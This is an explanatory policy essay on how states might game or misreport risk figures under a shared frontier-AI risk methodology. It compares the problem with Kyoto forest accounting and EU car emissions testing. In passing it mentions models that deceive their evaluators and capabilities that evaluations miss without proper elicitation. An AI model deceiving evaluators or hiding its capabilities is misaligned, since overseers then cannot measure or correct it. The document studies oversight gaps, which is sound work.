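# How states could game a common method for estimating AI risk, and what would deter them

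## What is a common risk methodology, and why would a state understate its risk?

A common risk methodology is an agreed procedure that every participating state uses to estimate and report its own risk. No binding methodology of this kind exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, although states already report on themselves under shared rules in other fields, such as greenhouse gas emissions and weapons. The risk here is of a catastrophe, such as a system helping someone make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, or operators losing control of a system. Governments that wanted to limit this risk together would need comparable figures. Each would probably have to produce its own, because the developers, test results and security secrets are on its territory. A state could then follow the agreed procedure and still report too little risk.

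As of early December 2026, the nearest thing to a shared method comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. China is not a member. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance, explains how to run tests that software grades automatically. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the aim is to make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance does not cover interpreting results, testing safeguards, testing agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), or studying how much a model helps a person with a task.

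The European Union has gone further, but its rules bind companies. The AI Act puts duties on firms that offer the most advanced models, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Firms can meet those duties through a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, published online by the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, each firm writes and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so two firms can follow the same Code and apply different limits. Each firm also estimates the probability and severity of every risk it identifies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

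Elsewhere, guidance and proposals have not yet produced an agreed way to turn evidence into a figure for a state's risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it has no legal force, and the binding Chinese rules apply to services for the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), six companies signed a White House accord in September that has no formal enforcement mechanism, and about 400 scientists want an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board and the EU is again pressing for a global pact, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Washington and Beijing have opened a dialogue in which, according to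 Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they aim to share practices for testing advanced models.

### The parts of a method

The parts of such a method are easier to see in a small case. Suppose the households in a block of flats agree that each will estimate its own chance of a serious kitchen fire in the coming year. They settle on one formula: the number of times someone leaves a pan unattended, times the chance that such a pan catches fire, times the share of fires that the alarm and extinguisher fail to stop. One household counts 20 unattended pans. The formula puts the chance of fire at 1 in 500 per pan. The household believes that its equipment stops 90% of fires, so 10% get through:

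20 × 1/500 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 0.4% a year.

Anyone above 0.5% has to fit sprinklers, so this household does not.

| Part | Meaning | In the flats | In a frontier AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Evidence that goes into the method | 20 unattended pans | A test result, or a count of systems |
| Parameter | A value the method needs but the evidence does not fix | Equipment stops 90% of fires | The share of attacks that safeguards stop |
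| Reporting boundary | The line between what a reporter must count and what it may leave out | The kitchen counts, the balcony barbecue does not | Only models above a certain size count |
| Baseline | The level against which a later result is compared | The first year's 0.4% | A state's first reported figure |
| Tolerable level | The agreed amount of risk above which the reporter must act | 0.5% | A level above which a state must restrict development |

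If the household assumes that its equipment stops only 80% of fires, the figure doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. If instead the rules count the barbecue, which adds 0.2 percentage points, the figure rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. Either change puts the household over the limit, even though the flat is no more dangerous than before.

Proposals for AI treaties already contain several of these parts. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most set the boundary by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposed thresholds span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so a model well above one treaty's threshold could fall below another's. One proposal sets its limits in words. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody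 could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist.

Turning inputs into a risk figure is harder for AI than for kitchens. A household can ask the fire brigade how often extinguishers work, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Test results are a poor substitute. Scores change with the wording of the prompts, as Scholefield and colleagues note, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to a novice who wants a weapon. They also cite UK AISI's own view, from 2024, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An AI method would therefore have to rely on parameters that experts set by judgement, and each of those gives a state some room to understate its risk.

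### What a state gains from a low figure, and from a high one

No state has yet submitted a risk estimate under such a method, so one can only infer the incentives from treaty proposals and current government behaviour. The most obvious benefit of a low estimate is fewer obligations. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. A state that stays under the threshold spares its developers the audits and, more importantly, the pause, which does the most damage when a rival's laboratories keep working.

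A low figure would also help a state in negotiations, because governments consider AI safety together with their strategic position. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, has called for slower development at the frontier alongside measures to keep the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to weigh the competitive consequences of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. A state with a low figure can ask others to move first, and its rivals have no high figure to quote when they ask it for concessions.

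Protecting military secrets gives a state another reason to understate its risk. To count a military system, the state would have to document what the system can do and how well its safeguards hold, and it will not want a rival to read that. Leaving the system out protects the secret and lowers the risk estimate as a side effect. Governments are already reluctant to put much about this subject in writing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026 that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

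The incentive reverses when the rules measure progress from a starting point. Suppose the block of flats drops its limit and asks every household to halve its risk from the first year's figure. One household assumes 80% for its extinguisher in the first year and reports 0.8%. In the second year it finds the extinguisher's test certificate, moves to 90% and reports 0.4%. It has met the target without making its kitchen any safer. A neighbour who started at 0.4% has to make real changes to reach 0.2%. Land-use accounts under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave countries a similar reason to care about the starting level. An AI treaty that asked for percentage cuts, or paid states for improvement, would also reward a high first figure. If a tolerable level applied as well, the most convenient first figure would be just under it, such as 0.49% in the flats.

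A state that trails the leaders in AI may want every country's risk estimates to be high. Strict parameters raise all the estimates, but the resulting duties fall most heavily on the country with the most capable systems.

### Error, judgement, gaming and misreporting

The same low number can have different causes. For example, one input is a test of how well a model can plan a cyberattack. Testers have to elicit the capability by adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. NAAIMES warns that without good elicitation, evaluators may miss capabilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. A state could therefore report a low score because its elicitation was weak, even if the model is capable.

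A state may understate its risk by mistake, because its testers used a faulty prompt format and did not notice. It may also do so through honest judgement, because its testers had little money and thought the default settings were a fair guide to what the model could do. Reasonable people can disagree about this, since NAAIMES itself leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

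An understatement may also be gaming, which means using choices the rules allow to get a better result without the improvement that the result should show. In this case, the rules permitted either default or tuned settings, and officials chose the default because they expected it to produce a lower score. Misreporting means breaking the rules by reporting false data or hiding what a state must report. In that case, the rules required the state to report every run, and officials withheld a tuned run with a high score. An inspector with access to the records can establish that officials withheld a run, but it is much harder to establish why they chose one permitted setting over another.

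In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, a study of car emissions ratings, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) define gaming as g = x − m, where x is the true attribute and m is the value the firm reports. The definition works in their model because the firm knows x and outsiders can estimate it later from the fuel drivers buy. For AI catastrophe, nobody knows the true risk, including the reporting state, so a critic cannot measure the gap and has to argue from the choices the state made.

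The first of those choices come while negotiators are still writing the rules. A state that wins a boundary that excludes military systems, or a generous standard value for safeguards, will get a low figure even if it applies the rules honestly. The EU's experience suggests how much a boundary can affect what the rules cover. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the heaviest duties. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

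Once the rules are in force, officials choose among the tests and parameter values the rules allow. When the parties later set a new baseline, a state that has spent years making its risk look low has a reason to make it look high for a while. This could happen often in AI, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, so any threshold goes out of date. One treaty draft that Scholefield and colleagues review has the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and two other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. The parties could also reopen the baseline at each revision.

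### Goodhart's law and the state as promoter

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reynaert and Sallee note that the economist Charles Goodhart was concerned with monetary policy. A central bank may observe that some measure of the money supply moves with spending and prices. When it tries to steer the economy by holding that measure down, banks and borrowers shift into kinds of credit that the measure leaves out, and the old relationship weakens even if nobody lies.

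In Reynaert and Sallee's model, which builds on this idea, a firm can get a better rating by improving the product or by gaming the test, and both cost money. The firm games the test more when policy makes a good rating more valuable. Applying this to states is an inference, but the gap in effort between improving and gaming looks at least as wide for them. Lowering the real risk from a frontier model may mean delaying it for months, whereas moving a parameter within its permitted range may take a few meetings.

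Under a common method, a state would report on an industry that it also wants to see grow, and it would not answer to a regulator as a firm does. Officials who should report a high figure would work for a government that relies on the same developers for jobs, tax revenue and military advantage. Trump has said that the United States is proud to lead the world in AI and opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. The federal centre that tests AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The EU's AI Office also works on both enforcement and innovation, and its staff gave updates on both at a November meeting that Uuk describes. These examples don't show that anyone has understated a risk, but they do mean that the pressure to do so would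 come from inside the reporting government.

Pressure against understating risk may be weak. A state would depend on its developers for much of the evidence, and in an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups object that the most demanding EU duties already rely on companies' own declarations. The public might not complain either. Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers can benefit when firms game a costly regulation, because gaming keeps prices down, so the customers who would normally punish a deceptive firm have little reason to. Citizens who get useful AI products sooner are in a similar position, and part of the danger falls on people in other countries. Rival governments are therefore the most likely critics of a low figure, but they would have their own reasons to call it too low.

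## How did countries use Kyoto's land-use rules to improve their accounts?

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries, first for 2008 to 2012 and later for 2013 to 2020. Each government compiled its own figures under shared rules. Most entries covered emissions, such as those from power stations and cars, but the land-use account could show either net emissions or net absorption. A growing forest is a sink because it absorbs carbon dioxide (CO₂), while a forest that people clear or burn is a source. Carbon that the land absorbed could offset emissions from coal and oil, so a country whose land-use account looked good could burn more fuel and still meet its target.

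Governments negotiated Kyoto's land-use rules with some idea of how much carbon their own forests would absorb or release, much as states negotiating a method for estimating AI risk would know something about their own AI systems.

### Gross-net and net-net accounting

Suppose a country's forests absorbed 100 units of CO₂ in 1990 and absorb 80 a year now. Under gross-net accounting, the country counts everything its forests absorb during the commitment period (the years a target covers), so it earns a credit of 80 a year. Under net-net accounting, it subtracts the amount absorbed in 1990, the base year, from the same 80, which leaves a debit of 20 a year. Gross-net accounting is so named because it leaves forests out of the base year (gross) but includes them in the commitment period (net).

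Gross-net accounting gives a country credit for trees that would have grown anyway, while net-net accounting penalises a country whose forests are ageing and growing more slowly, even if they are managed as well as before.

Germany's forests absorbed about 58.2 million tonnes (Mt) of CO₂ a year in the first commitment period, 17.4 Mt less than in 1990. Net-net accounting would have given Germany a debit of 17.4 Mt a year. The negotiators chose gross-net accounting for forests, which gave it a sink of 58.2 Mt, although a cap allowed it to claim only about 4.5 Mt. Even with the cap, the choice of gross-net accounting improved Germany's accounts by about 21.9 Mt a year.

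Published versions of these figures do not make clear whether they are yearly amounts or five-year totals, but the cap helps to settle this. Germany's entry in UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), the UN climate convention's text of what became Decision 16/CMP.1, is 1.24 Mt of carbon a year. A tonne of carbon corresponds to 44/12 tonnes of CO₂, so:

1.24 × 44/12 = 4.55 Mt of CO₂ a year, or 22.7 Mt over five years.

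The 4.5 Mt is therefore a yearly amount, and the other figures probably are too. Together they imply that German forests absorbed about 75.5 Mt in 1990, close to the roughly 73 Mt a year that *Options for accounting carbon sequestration in German forests* (Krug, Koehl and colleagues, 2009) reports for 2002.

Germany had a reasonable objection to 1990 as a baseline. Two storms, Vivian and Wiebke, brought down so much timber early that year that the government restricted felling in 1990 and 1991 to support prices. With fewer trees cut, forests absorbed an unusually large amount of carbon. Krug and colleagues argue that net-net accounting from 1990 would have penalised Germany in every foreseeable period, whatever it did, for missing an unrealistic level. They also conclude that the choice of accounting rule can turn a source into a sink on paper, or the reverse.

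### Choices that negotiators wrote into the rules

Kyoto required countries to count forests that people had planted or cleared since 1990. In the first period, countries could choose whether to count revegetation and the management of existing forests, cropland and grazing land. Japan inserted this option at the last minute, according to *LULUCF in the post-2012 regime* (Macintosh, 2011). LULUCF stands for land use, land-use change and forestry. A country could forecast the result for each optional activity and include only those it expected to earn credits.

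A country had to fix its choice before the period began, and land that entered the account had to stay in it. The option was still useful to Canada, whose managed forests absorbed about 100 Mt in some years between 1990 and 2007 and emitted about 170 Mt in others, depending on fires and other natural disturbances. Canada left forest management out of its account, so a bad run of fires couldn't push it over its limit.

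Countries could also choose, within limits, how to define a forest. Under the UNFCCC's 2001 text, each country set minimum values for tree cover (between 10% and 30%), area (between 0.05 and 1 hectare) and tree height (between 2 and 5 metres). Clearing woodland with 20% cover could therefore count as deforestation in one country but not in its neighbour. A country had to keep its values for the whole period and explain any difference from what it had reported to bodies such as the UN Food and Agriculture Organization.

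Countries could also choose which forests counted as managed. The definition covered any "system of practices for stewardship and use of forest land", which can describe nearly all of a country's forests or only those where foresters are at work. Macintosh points out that countries could therefore leave out areas that were carbon sources and include areas that were sinks. Japan counted only forests where it carried out thinning or similar work. For the second period, Australia proposed an area equal to about 10% of the forest in its national inventory. A narrow boundary has a legitimate purpose, which is to credit countries for forests that people have actively managed, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had suggested that approach in 2003. But it also makes the account depend on where the country draws the boundary.

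### The forest management caps

Negotiators knew that gross-net accounting would give countries credits for forest growth that no policy had caused, so they tried to remove most of those credits with a cap on forest management. In principle, a country could claim no more than 15% of what its forests absorbed or 3% of its base-year emissions, whichever was lower. According to the UNFCCC's text, the parties also considered national circumstances, including how much effort a country needed to meet its target. The table compares some of the resulting caps with the sinks that countries reported in 2011 for 2008 and 2009.

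| Country | Cap, Mt of carbon a year | Cap, Mt of CO₂ a year | Reported forest sink, Mt of CO₂ a year | Share it could claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 33.00 | 121.0 | 508.5 | 24% |
| Japan | 13.00 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 100% |
| Germany | 1.24 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 22% |
| France | 0.88 | 3.2 | 75.2 | 4% |
| Sweden | 0.58 | 2.1 | 41.2 | 5% |

Japan could claim its whole sink, while France could claim a twenty-fifth of a larger one. On the 15% rule, Japan's limit would have been about 7 Mt of CO₂, not 47.7 Mt. Russia first received a cap of 17.63 Mt of carbon, and the same conference then raised it to 33.00 Mt. Canada negotiated 12.00 Mt and never used it, because it left forest management out of its account. Countries could also ask for a new cap if they had better data, and Italy later raised its own from 0.18 to 2.78 Mt of carbon. (The German sink in the table is much smaller than the 58.2 Mt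 given earlier, because Germany later revised its figures.)

These exceptions followed the collapse of talks in The Hague in late 2000 and the withdrawal of the United States in March 2001. When negotiators met again in Bonn that July, Macintosh explains, countries that had opposed generous forest credits gave way to keep Russia, Japan and Canada in the treaty. Based on figures for 2008 and 2009, 24 countries stood to claim about 246 Mt of CO₂ a year from forest management. That was 2.3% of their base-year emissions, or just over half of the 4.4% cut they had together promised.

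A cap also has a drawback, because once a country reaches it, as in Germany's case, the government gains no credit for improving its forests further. Krug and colleagues compare this with a discount, under which a country claims a fixed share of its sink, such as 15%. The incentive is then small, but it continues as the sink grows.

### Article 3.7 and Australia's baseline

Australia gained a different kind of advantage, through its 1990 baseline. Most countries left land use out of theirs, but Article 3.7 of the protocol let countries whose land was a net source of emissions in 1990 add their emissions from deforestation. Australia's deforestation emissions had been high in 1990 and had since fallen because of the climate and market conditions. According to Macintosh, Australia threatened not to sign unless it could count them.

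A simple example shows why this was so valuable. Suppose a country emitted 100 units from fuel and industry in 1990 and 30 from clearing land, and its target allows 108% of the baseline. Under the usual rule, its limit is 108 units. If clearing still causes 10 units in the commitment period, that leaves 98 for everything else. With clearing in the baseline, the limit becomes:

1.08 × (100 + 30) = 140.4.

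With the same 10 units of emissions from clearing, fuel and industry can emit 130.4 units, or 30% more than in 1990. The country can emit this much even if clearing fell for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

Australia's target was 108% of its 1990 emissions. Macintosh calculates that Article 3.7 made this equivalent to 142% under the accounting that applied to most other countries. The offset was worth about 90 Mt a year during the first period. He writes that the other negotiators did not know how large it would be when they accepted it.

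Australia had also asked for a lenient target, arguing that cutting emissions would cost it more than it would cost other countries. A government research agency had predicted that returning to 1990 levels by 2010 would reduce national expenditure by 2.6% without emissions trading. The studies before Kyoto left out land use. In 2002, once negotiators had settled most of the detailed rules, the same agency estimated that the treaty would cost 0.15% of national product in 2010. The two estimates concern different targets and use different economic measures, so land use cannot explain the whole difference. But the earlier estimate helped Australia win a generous target while omitting the offset that would make that target easy to meet.

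The draft amendment in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2012) also kept the Article 3.7 exception for the second commitment period.

### Forest reference levels

For the second period, countries had to count forest management, as UNFCCC's *Accounting of activities under Article 3, paragraphs 3 and 4* (2018) explains to trainee reviewers. This ended the option to leave it out. The old caps gave way to a reference level, a statement of how much carbon a country's forests would absorb or emit if it carried on as before. The credit was the difference:

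credit = what the forests absorb − what the reference level says they would absorb.

In principle this solves the problem of older forests. If everyone expects a forest to absorb less as it ages, the reference level falls too, and the country gets neither a credit nor a debit for ageing. It can earn a credit only if the forest absorbs more than expected.

A country could earn credits by projecting more logging than took place. According to the UNFCCC's *Synthesis report of the technical assessments of the forest management reference level* (2011), Austria's forests were absorbing about 7.3 Mt of CO₂ a year, but Austria submitted a reference level of 2.1 Mt because it expected loggers to cut more than the forests grew. If that extra logging never happened and the forests went on absorbing 7.3 Mt, Austria would earn a credit of 5.2 Mt a year even though the amount they absorbed hadn't changed.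 EU members using a common model also projected an 8% rise in harvest demand, and Switzerland assumed 35% more harvested trees. Canada, by contrast, assumed that logging would continue at its average rate for 1990 to 2009.

Environmental groups objected that the rules did not say which historical period to use for the projection, so a country could try several and keep the one that gave the easiest reference level to meet. They also objected to the planned logging itself, since most countries projected harvests above past levels. Their third concern was that emissions from burning wood for fuel could go uncounted. Energy accounts treat burning wood as free of emissions, on the assumption that the forest account records the loss when the tree is cut. But the forest account shows no debit if the reference level already includes that cutting.

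Russia, Norway and Belarus proposed their 1990 sink as their reference level instead of a projection, and Japan proposed zero, which amounts to gross-net accounting. The 1990 level favoured Norway, whose forests had absorbed 11.4 Mt that year but were absorbing about 32.7 Mt by 2008 and 2009. Germany and Austria, which expected their sinks to shrink, used projections. Several countries may have chosen the method that favoured them, but Belarus gained nothing from using 1990, since its sink then was slightly above its later average. France and Spain also set levels above the average sink they had reported for 1990 to 2009.

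Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state with a strong interest in real cuts, had warned that countries would be able to choose their own method and assumptions, so nobody could compare the results (Tuvalu 2011). It doubted that reviewers would be able to question the data properly, and wanted one net-net rule for everyone. In a 2010 presentation, Tuvalu had suggested using the previous commitment period as the base. This would keep the unusual storms of 1990 out of the baseline, but a country could log heavily in one period to lower its baseline, then earn credits in the next when logging returned to normal. Krug and colleagues also noted this risk, although they expected such a baseline to encourage stable forests in the long run.

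### How large were the potential credits?

Assuming that every country's forests kept absorbing CO₂ at their average rate from 1990 to 2009, the credits would total about 730 Mt of CO₂ a year, measured against the levels countries first submitted and excluding Canada. Russia accounts for more than half. A published total of 919 Mt treats Russia's level as a net emission of 94.7 Mt, but the UNFCCC's synthesis lists it as a sink of that size.

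The 730 Mt shows how generous the proposed levels were, but it greatly overstates the credit countries could use, because much of it would have gone to countries without second-period targets. Russia and Japan told the UNFCCC in December 2010 that they would not take on targets for the second period, and Canada did the same in June 2011, according to the UNFCCC's report from the 2011 conference. Without Russia and Japan, the total falls to about 250 Mt. A new cap, at 3.5% of base-year emissions, would have reduced it further. The second-period amendment also entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

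Critics' figures need the same checking as governments'. *LULUCF* (2010), published in ECO, the newsletter of the campaign coalition Climate Action Network, put New Zealand's uncounted logging emissions at 66% of its base-year emissions. Comparing the level New Zealand submitted a few months later with its average for 1990 to 2009 gives about 16%, which is still large next to its pledge to cut emissions by 10% to 20%.

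### What the technical assessment changed

Unlike the caps, the reference levels went through a review. Six teams of six experts examined the submissions over two weeks in May and June 2011. Half of the experts came from developed countries and half from developing ones.

UNFCCC's synthesis shows that the review found mistakes. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Poland revised their levels, mainly to correct data errors, add missing emissions or make forest areas match their inventories. Most of the 14 EU countries that shared a model reran it with corrected data. Russia's submission was inconsistent with its inventory, and a corrected calculation raised its 1990 sink from 94.7 to 116.3 Mt. Italy's level rose from 14.3 to 21.2 Mt. Both changes meant that forests had to absorb more before the country earned credits.

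Other revisions made the levels easier to beat. Romania's expected sink fell from 28.0 to 15.4 Mt after the treaty's compliance committee had found fault with its inventory, and the reviewers had no time to check the new figure. The EU's combined level, not counting wood products, became 7.7 Mt a year easier to beat after the review. The reviewers' task was to make the figures consistent, and an honest correction can make a level easier or harder to beat, so the success of a review can't be measured by how much stricter the numbers become.

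The reviewers were less able to test the expectations behind the numbers. They assumed that countries' inventory methods were accurate and focused on how each country had used them to set its level. For Germany, they found too little documentation to assess the harvest rates its model predicted. They told France that its scenario was not "business as usual", although France had set one of the stricter levels. In each case, they recommended that the country provide more information or an explanation.

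The model in New Zealand's submission underestimated the area of forest logged by 30% in 2009 and 24% in 2010. This left too many trees available for cutting in the model during the years the target would cover. The reference level might therefore have included more logging emissions than were likely, and New Zealand would receive credits for any that did not occur. The reviewers suggested rerunning the model with a limit on the cutting of overmature forest.

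ECO's *LULUCF Reference Levels* (2011) accepted that the review had done its job but still called the policy "deeply, irrevocably flawed". The reviewers had checked whether each level was transparent and technically sound. Nobody had asked them whether a country should be allowed to increase logging without a penalty, which was the campaigners' main concern.

### The defence of flexible rules

A single strict rule would also have produced unfair accounts. Much of central Europe's forest was replanted in the early and middle twentieth century. By 1990 many of these trees were at the age when they absorb carbon quickly, and their absorption would later slow whatever a government did. Under net-net accounting, two countries that managed their forests equally well could get opposite results because their forests were planted at different times.

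Fires, storms and droughts add to the problem, since a single bad season can outweigh the effects of years of policy. Portugal accounted for its fires with an average that excluded the two worst years and the two mildest. This is a good example of flexibility with some discipline, because it removes extremes that help the country as well as those that hurt it.

The best solution would have been to separate the effects of human effort from those of nature. In 2001 the negotiators invited the IPCC to develop practical methods for removing the effects of past planting, extra carbon dioxide in the air and nitrogen pollution. Its scientists replied in 2003 that they could not yet offer a method that worked across a broad range of activities and circumstances. Caps and reference levels took the place of this measurement, which nobody could make, as expert-set parameters would in an AI method.

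The political defence is stronger still. After the American withdrawal, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, and it would have been much weaker without Japan. A supporter of the caps could reasonably say that the alternative to a lenient treaty was no treaty. That explains why countries received a concession, but not why it took the form of forest credits. Negotiators could have openly given Japan an easier target. The credits let Japan keep an impressive headline target, with the concession recorded in an appendix.

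### Which cases were gaming?

Gaming differs from an open concession in that the other parties did not know what they were giving away. Both stay within the rules, and they can produce equally misleading numbers.

On this test, the caps for Russia, Japan and Canada were open concessions. Every party could read the figures before agreeing to them, and compare Japan's 13.00 Mt of carbon with France's 0.88 Mt. No government had to manipulate its report to get the resulting credits, but the credits did not represent any new effort, so the treaty achieved less than its headline targets suggested.

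Article 3.7 is harder to classify. Australia asked for the clause openly and the others accepted it. However, if Macintosh is right that they did not know how large its effect would be, they could not weigh what they were conceding. Australia's cost estimates also left out the land-use credits that would have weakened its case for a lenient target. That comes close to gaming the negotiation, even though Australia followed the rules afterwards. This suggests that AI negotiators would need to see how each proposed exception changes each state's figure before they accept it.

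In Kyoto's first commitment period, a country could leave out a land-use activity when it expected a debit, which was gaming in effect. Negotiators had deliberately created that option, so they share the blame. A clearer case would be a country that defined its managed forest to include areas that absorb carbon and exclude areas that emit it. The rules allowed this, but only a government's internal records could show that it chose the boundary for that reason.

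The reference levels reflect honest judgement as well as possible gaming, and a government can benefit greatly from a forecast that its own scientists believed. Germany's is the most instructive example. Its 2011 submission expected forests to absorb only 2.1 Mt a year, not counting wood products. If they had kept absorbing 58.2 Mt, Germany would have earned credits for 56.1 Mt a year before the cap. Krug and colleagues, of a federal research institute, had published a similar expectation in 2009. In the scenario they thought most likely, ageing trees, higher timber prices and demand for wood fuel would turn German forests into a net source as early as 2008 to 2012. They were wrong by a wide margin, but their reasons were public and plausible.

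### The dispute since Kyoto

The European Union kept reference levels for its members after 2020 but tried to close the loophole critics had found. In 2016 the European Commission proposed that countries base their projections on how they had managed forests from 1990 to 2009, which would stop them from choosing a convenient historical period or adding planned logging to the baseline. In 2017 the European Parliament voted for 2000 to 2012 instead. That period would have included more of the years in which governments promoted wood fuel, so more logging for fuel would have counted as normal. The 2018 regulation settled on 2000 to 2009 for the levels that applied from 2021 to 2025.

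Campaigners still thought the rule for those years was unambitious, since it required only that a country's land not produce a net debit. Each level still depended on a national model. For 2026 to 2030, the EU has changed the approach again and based national targets on the emissions and removals that countries report for all their land, compared with their average for 2016 to 2018. This gives governments less room to choose a projection, but ageing forests and bad fire seasons once again count against a country.

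Recalculation also matters, because countries regularly revise their land-use accounts for past years as they get new forest surveys and better soil models. In its 2011 inventory, Germany reported a forest sink of about 20.5 Mt a year for 2008 and 2009, but the later figure for the first commitment period is 58.2 Mt. Forest policy can't explain the difference, since both figures describe largely the same trees in the same years.

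A country gains from such a revision if it updates the result but not the baseline. Suppose its forests absorb 50 units against a baseline, or reference level, of 40, for a credit of 10. A better survey then finds that the forests have always absorbed 20 units more than estimated. If the country updates both numbers, the credit stays at 10 (70 − 60). If it updates only the result, the credit rises to 30 (70 − 40). Correcting reference levels whenever countries recalculate their forest data would prevent this, and UNFCCC reviewers recommended doing so.

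Updating both the base-year and current figures does not always cancel the effect, however. If a country cleared more land in its base year than it does now, and scientists conclude that each cleared hectare releases more carbon than they had thought, its base-year emissions rise by more than its current ones and it appears to have made a larger cut. Australia's targets for 2030 and 2035 are open to this effect because they require cuts from 2005 levels and count land use. Such a revision may be scientifically sound and also help the government that publishes it. An outsider would want to know whether the government adopts unfavourable revisions as quickly as favourable ones.

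## How did cars pass emissions tests while polluting more on the road?

Official emissions figures for cars can be checked against independent measurements, which Kyoto's reviewers could seldom do with government forecasts. Each model's official figure comes from a laboratory test, and anyone who knows how much fuel its drivers buy and how far they travel can compare that figure with emissions on the road. In Europe, the gap between the two grew large after governments based fines and taxes on the official figure.

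The rules cover two kinds of pollution. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) warms the climate, and the EU limits the average CO₂ rating across all the new cars a manufacturer sells. A car's CO₂ output depends on how much fuel it burns, so a CO₂ rating is in effect a fuel-consumption rating. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) damage people's lungs, and every model has to stay under a fixed NOx limit. Carmakers lowered their CO₂ ratings largely by means that the rules tolerated, whereas the Volkswagen scandal involved NOx and software that the law banned.

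### How type approval works

A manufacturer must obtain type approval before it can sell a new model in the EU. A national authority certifies that a prototype meets more than 70 safety, environmental and technical requirements, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024). The manufacturer can apply to any national authority, and the approval is valid in every member state. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for the cars it builds to that design. The CO₂ figure on the certificate is the one that counts towards the manufacturer's target.

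Until 2017 that figure came from a test procedure called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A professional driver put the car on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, and followed a set sequence of speeds and accelerations while instruments captured the exhaust. Testers also let the car coast to measure how much air and tyres slowed it. A fixed cycle makes different models comparable, but it also lets engineers know in advance exactly what the engine will have to do.

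The manufacturer had influence at almost every step. It supplied the test car, paid the independent laboratory that ran the test, and chose the authority that approved the result. That authority was often in the manufacturer's home country and worked for a government that wanted the local car industry to do well.

### Permitted ways to lower the result

The rules did not expressly forbid manufacturers from modifying the test car. They took out optional equipment to save weight. For the coasting test, they taped over the seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and roof racks, and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine to run most efficiently at the speeds in the test cycle. American rules specified much more explicitly what a test car had to be like.

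Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, a later version of the study that supplied the definition of gaming above, measured how far ratings had moved from real driving. They used records from Travelcard, a Dutch company that provides fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. A driver who fills up swipes the card and types in the odometer reading, so the records hold both the litres bought and the distance driven. After removing unreliable entries they had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers. They calculated the gap like this:

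gap = (road consumption − official consumption) / official consumption.

The average visit involved 45 litres for 671 km, or 6.7 litres per 100 km. If such a car were officially rated at 4.5 litres per 100 km, the gap would be (6.7 − 4.5) / 4.5, or 49%.

The average gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was between 12% and 20% for models released between 1998 and 2006, but almost 55% for 2014 models. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false.

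The timing is strong evidence of gaming and makes this a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Consumer labels had used NEDC ratings for about a decade without much change in the gap. The EU announced a binding CO₂ standard in 2007, adopted it in 2009 and phased it in from 2012. No manufacturer met the standard in 2007, and without changes to their cars they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to the ratings.

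Changes in driving habits don't appear to explain why the gap between test and road results grew. People with company cars rarely pay for their own fuel and may drive harder than others. That could widen the gap in any one year, but it would explain the rise only if their habits had become steadily worse. Reynaert and Sallee still found a rise when they compared cars of different release years driven in the same month and controlled for the model, fuel type and distance each person drove in a year. Allowing for the car's age reduced the estimated increase by 2014 from 41 to 34 percentage points, which is still large.

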